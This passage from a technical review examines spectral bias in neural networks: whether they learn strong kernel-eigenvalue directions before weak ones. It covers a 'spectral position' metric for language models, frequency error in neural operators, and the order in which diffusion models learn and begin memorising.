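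An exponent of 1 in width is weak evidence for crowding, because the random fluctuations described by Bahri and colleagues produce the same exponent. A better test would change how often the features occur and measure the exponent again. It should stay near 1 in a strongly crowded model, while the spectral account predicts b − 1 on hard tasks, which changes with the features' shares of the error.

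## Do deep networks learn strong directions before weak ones?

A theory can match a measured exponent for the wrong reason, so we should also check the order in which networks learn. Many experiments have found that networks learn from simple to complex. These experiments use several definitions of "simple", only one of which is having a large kernel eigenvalue.

### Low frequencies and simple statistics first

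The early experiments were about frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), which popularised the term "spectral bias", Rahaman and colleagues found that networks fit low frequencies before high ones.

Later work studied the order in which networks learn the statistics of their data. The mean is a first-order statistic. The covariance, which averages products of two variables, is second-order, and higher-order statistics average products of three or more. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2023, Refinetti and colleagues showed that networks trained by SGD first use the differences between class means, then covariances, and only later higher-order statistics. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues extended this result to real data. Early in training, a network's loss falls on simplified data that share only the low-order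 statistics of the real data. This loss later rises because the network comes to rely on statistics that the simplified data lack.

Language models show a similar order. In 2025, Michaelov and colleagues found that a model's predictions first correlate with the overall frequencies of single words, then with those of word pairs, then with those of triples. Chang and Bergen located a small part of the network that forms early in training and predicts the next word from the current one alone. According to Biderman and colleagues, these patterns hold across model sizes and architectures. Kunstner and Bach's linear model explains why a network would learn pairs that begin with a common word sooner than pairs that begin with a rare one, but it can't explain why pairs come before triples because it contains only pairs.

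### Three different orders

Frequency is how rapidly a function varies, and statistical order is how many variables a pattern combines. The kernel eigenvalue measures how fast gradient descent changes the network's output along a direction. Of the three, only the eigenvalue appears in the derivation of power-law curves.

Lower frequencies often have larger eigenvalues when the inputs have few dimensions and are evenly spread, because the eigenfunctions are then waves. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives a simple exception, a model that adds up sine waves with adjustable heights. If the sample points are spaced so that the waves are uncorrelated, gradient descent learns every frequency at the same rate. With other spacings, the directions of learning are mixtures of waves, so no single wave is learned at its own rate.

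For standard kernels, statistical order and eigenvalue predict the same learning order when the inputs have many independent components of similar variance. In that case, the eigenvalue of a polynomial shrinks by a factor of about d with each added degree, where d is the number of components. Gradient descent therefore learns linear functions, which can use only means and covariances, before quadratic ones. If the variances differ enough, gradient descent can learn a quadratic function of a high-variance component before a linear function of a low-variance one, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

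Ranking features by frequency can also give a different result from ranking them by statistical order. For example, the typical contrast between neighbouring pixels is a high-frequency feature of an image but only a second-order statistic.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that the real preference may be for patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, which in natural data happen to be low frequencies and low-order statistics. They also describe a case that nobody has classified, in which OpenFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to learn the three spatial dimensions one after another. Its early predictions are close to the best possible flattened versions of its final ones.

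### Measuring where in the spectrum a network learns

Directly testing whether a network learns directions in order of their eigenvalues requires the network's kernel. A language model's kernel is very large, with a row for every possible next token at every position in every text. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann et al., 2026) describes a way to measure an average over the spectrum without computing the kernel.

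Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. A small gradient step of size η lowers the loss by η times the squared length of this gradient, which is

‖Jᵀg‖² = gᵀJJᵀg = Σ λₖ(qₖ·g)².

Here JJᵀ is the tangent kernel, with eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors qₖ. The sum of the eigenvalues equals ‖J‖², the sum of the squares of all entries of J. Dividing by ‖g‖² and ‖J‖² gives the spectral position,

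χ = ‖Jᵀg‖² / (‖g‖² · ‖J‖²) = Σ γₖ²pₖ,

where γₖ² is the share of ‖g‖² along eigenvector k and pₖ is λₖ as a share of all the eigenvalues. Spectral position is therefore an average eigenvalue, weighted by where the remaining error gradient lies. It is close to 1 if one eigenvalue dominates and the gradient lies along it, and close to 0 if the gradient lies along weak directions.

In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, suppose both directions start with the same error under squared loss, so χ starts at 0.5. After 100 steps of size 0.1, almost all the remaining error lies along the weak direction, and χ has fallen to 0.01.

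The ratio contains only gradient lengths, which standard software can compute or estimate. When training uses small batches, the numerator becomes the inner product of two weight gradients, one from the current batch and one from held-out data. Nikolaou and colleagues measured χ at several hundred steps per run, which added an estimated 27% to 39% to the computation needed for training. They first checked the method on random-feature models with known spectra, and the measured values matched the theoretical formula. That check covers only the start of training, so it validates the measurement but not the interpretation of a change in χ.

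### Larger models reach lower values

The main experiments trained models with the architecture of Llama 2, Meta's language model, but much smaller. Eight models with 1.2 to 134 million parameters learned to predict the next token in SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories. Seven models with 0.1 to 12.5 million parameters learned to predict the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5M images. Each model made one pass over the data with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and each run was repeated from three random starting points.

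Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and larger models reached lower values. In the smaller models it levelled off while training continued. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this plateau as a limit on capacity and use the term "spectral reach" for how far into the weak directions a model can learn. Across models of different sizes trained with the same total compute, spectral position and test loss rose and fell together.

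Under ordinary settings, width also changes how strongly a network's features adapt, which could affect these results. To remove this difference, the researchers trained five vision transformers to classify CIFAR-5M images under maximal-update parameterisation, which adjusts initial weights and learning rates so that features adapt equally at every width. The larger transformers still reached lower values. Nobody has run this control on the Llama models.

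Another experiment tested the role of feature learning. The researchers trained only the last layer and froze the others, which were either random or taken from a fully trained model. Spectral position ended lower with the trained layers for every model size and both data sets. The kernel stays fixed in both cases, so the difference comes from features that the earlier training produced. These models overfitted late in training, which also lowers χ, so the comparison uses only the highest tenth of the values in each measurement window.

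When all layers trained, the kernel's total size ‖J‖² grew. This growth offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in χ, so the loss could keep falling faster than with a kernel of constant size. With random frozen layers, the kernel's size stayed constant.

### Other reasons for the average to fall

Strongest-first learning predicts all of these results, but a falling average doesn't show that the network learns individual directions in turn, because the average can also fall for other reasons.

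A change in the kernel itself could also lower χ. A kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues gives χ = 0.01 wherever the error lies. If training makes the eigenvalues more even, or if larger models have more even spectra, χ will be lower without any move towards weaker directions. The appendix to *Spectral Reach* shows that χ is the product of two factors, the alignment of the error gradient with the kernel and the concentration of the kernel's eigenvalues, but the main measurements give only the product.

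Unpredictable outcomes also lower χ. Suppose all eigenvalues are equal, so the network learns every direction at the same speed. The random part of the error averages out of the numerator, which compares two separate batches, but remains in ‖g‖². Under squared loss, χ is then proportional to E/(E + σ²), where E is the excess error and σ² is the noise variance. As E falls from σ² to a hundredth of σ², χ falls 50-fold, even though the network learns no direction before any other. Most of a language model's final loss is irreducible, and the formula for χ doesn't correct for noise, so noise could explain some of the measured fall in χ and some of the difference between model sizes.

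Another problem is that the right kernel depends on the optimizer. JJᵀ determines which directions plain gradient descent learns quickly, but AdamW rescales each weight's step and so changes which directions are learned quickly.

Nikolaou and colleagues defend their interpretation with three arguments. The theory of spectral bias predicts a falling χ, the order of model sizes stays the same after controlling for feature learning, and χ falls by much more than the kernel's total size grows. The third argument rules out that χ falls only because its denominator grows, but it doesn't address the shape of the spectrum or the noise.

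They also computed part of the kernel explicitly for a model with 3.8 million parameters, using one story and 40 of the 4,096 vocabulary entries. Between the start and the end of training, the error gradient shifted moderately towards smaller eigenvalues, and they expect a larger shift in the full kernel. This measurement is the most direct evidence in the paper because it separates the error from the spectrum. But it compares only two moments in the training of one small model, and noise would also cause a shift towards smaller eigenvalues because it spreads over all eigenvectors.

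Low χ and low loss are also only correlated, and a larger model could lower both. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the mechanism would take interventions, such as holding χ fixed during training, and that their results need testing on larger models and more tasks.

### A frequency bias without slow frequencies

The usual evidence for spectral bias was misleading in the main experiment of Ainslie and colleagues. They studied neural operators, which are networks that take one function as input and output another. The task was to solve the Poisson equation −u″ = f on an interval, with f and u given at 128 grid points. Each wave of frequency k in the solution u is the matching wave in f divided by a number that grows roughly as k², so u contains little high-frequency content.

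After training, an ordinary dense network had nearly the same absolute error at every frequency except the lowest ones. At all frequencies where the true wave is smaller than this error, the error reached its final level at about the same training step. The standard plot suggests instead that the network learned high frequencies last, because it shows relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the size of the true wave, and that size shrinks as frequency rises. An absolute error of 0.001 is a relative error of 0.1% for a wave of size 1, 1% for a wave of size 0.1, and 100% for a wave of size 0.001.

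The kernel explains the flat error. Ainslie and colleagues computed it for the last steps of training, including Adam's rescaling and the influence of training examples on one another. In the dense networks, each eigenvector was a mixture of many waves, as irregular as a random direction, so error left along a slow eigenvector is spread over all frequencies. When all frequencies were equally strong in f, about 60% of the dense nonlinear network's remaining squared error lay along directions that shrink by less than one part in 100,000 per step. These results are consistent with learning in order of eigenvalue and contradict learning in order of frequency. But they cover only the end of training, so they don't show the order over the whole run.

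Fourier neural operators, which have separate weights for each wave, did learn high frequencies more slowly when f was smooth. Their kernel's eigenvectors were single waves or mixtures of a few, and the rates fell steeply with frequency. The training data caused this difference in rates. In a single-layer linear model, the error in wave k decays at a rate equal to that wave's variance in f, which was k^(−4) for smooth inputs. The tenth wave therefore takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. If all waves have equal variance, they take the same time, even though the equation to be solved is unchanged.

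This experiment shows that a relative error that grows with frequency is not evidence of slow learning. It doesn't overturn the early findings on frequency, because those concerned how rapidly a network's output changes with its input, while Ainslie and colleagues measured waves within the output.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solved the training dynamics of a linear denoiser. The weights along an eigenvector of the data covariance with variance λₖ converge at a rate proportional to λₖ + σ², where σ² is the variance of the added noise. Combining all noise levels, they found that the generated images reach the correct variance along that eigenvector after a training time roughly proportional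 to 1/λₖ.

They then measured this time in nonlinear networks by generating images throughout training. The table gives results for directions whose variance grew during training. An exponent of α means the time is proportional to λₖ^(−α).

| Network | Data | Exponent α | Extra time for a tenfold smaller variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear denoiser (theory) | Any | About 1 | 10 times as long |
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 512 dimensions | 1.05 | 11 times as long |
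| Fully connected | Photographs of faces | 0.48 | 3 times as long |
| Convolutional U-Net | Photographs of faces | About 0 | None |

The fully connected networks learned strong directions first, though less markedly on images than the theory predicts. The U-Net, the standard architecture for image diffusion, learned them almost simultaneously. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that its small filters link the learning of many directions, because each filter acts on every patch of the image. Narrow convolutional networks with 4 channels learned more slowly and in a clearer order than wide ones with 128.

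This result is evidence against using the covariance of whole images to predict what a U-Net learns first. The experiment did not measure the eigenvalues of the U-Net's own kernel, so the network may still learn directions with larger kernel eigenvalues first. The order may also depend on the form of the data. *Delving into Latent Spectral Biasing of Video VAEs for Superior Diffusability* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on compressed video tended to learn stronger correlations faster.

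A U-Net may learn covariances before higher-order statistics, even if it learns the separate directions of the covariance together. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on real images and on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from both, so it was using no higher-order statistics. After that, it did better on the real images.

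Bardone and colleagues proved a similar result for a denoiser with one hidden unit. Their data have d dimensions and two special directions. The first has an unusually large variance, while the second has the same variance as the rest but a non-Gaussian distribution, so the covariance doesn't reveal it. Ignoring constants, SGD finds the first direction with slightly more than d examples but needs at least about d³ to find the second.

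For images with 1,024 pixels, d³ is about a billion, far more examples than the U-Net seems to need. The proof suggests that this may be because the hidden variables behind the two directions are positively correlated. In that case, learning the second direction also takes only slightly more than d examples, provided the initial weights have suitable signs. What the network learns from simple statistics can then help it learn the complex ones.

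*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from an intervention, that small eigenvalues matter late in training. It studies why diffusion models first generate new images and only later copy their training images. A diffusion model is trained on each image many times with different noise. In a solvable fixed-feature model, this repetition splits the kernel's eigenvalues into two groups. The large ones correspond to features shared by the whole data set, and the small ones to the noise patterns around individual images. The ratio between the two groups and the delay before copying starts both grow in proportion to the number of images.

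An experiment on photographs of faces used a fixed convolutional kernel and kept only its strongest directions. The number of directions needed to produce plausible faces hardly depended on the number of training images, but the number at which the model began copying those images grew in proportion to how many there were. With all directions included, the model reproduced its training images.

Urfin and colleagues then trained a U-Net on 256 faces, allowing its features to change. The kernel's eigenvalues changed during training but remained in two groups. In a second run, they added a weight penalty and kept adjusting its strength to the eigenvalue at the boundary between the groups, which suppressed learning along the weaker directions. Over 10,000 steps, the penalised U-Net copied no training images and its test loss was no worse, whereas about half of the unpenalised U-Net's images were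 copies. A weight penalty can affect a network in other ways, but the fact that this strength prevented copying supports the link between small eigenvalues and late learning. The experiment separates only two groups, so it doesn't show whether the U-Net learns the directions within each group from strongest to weakest.
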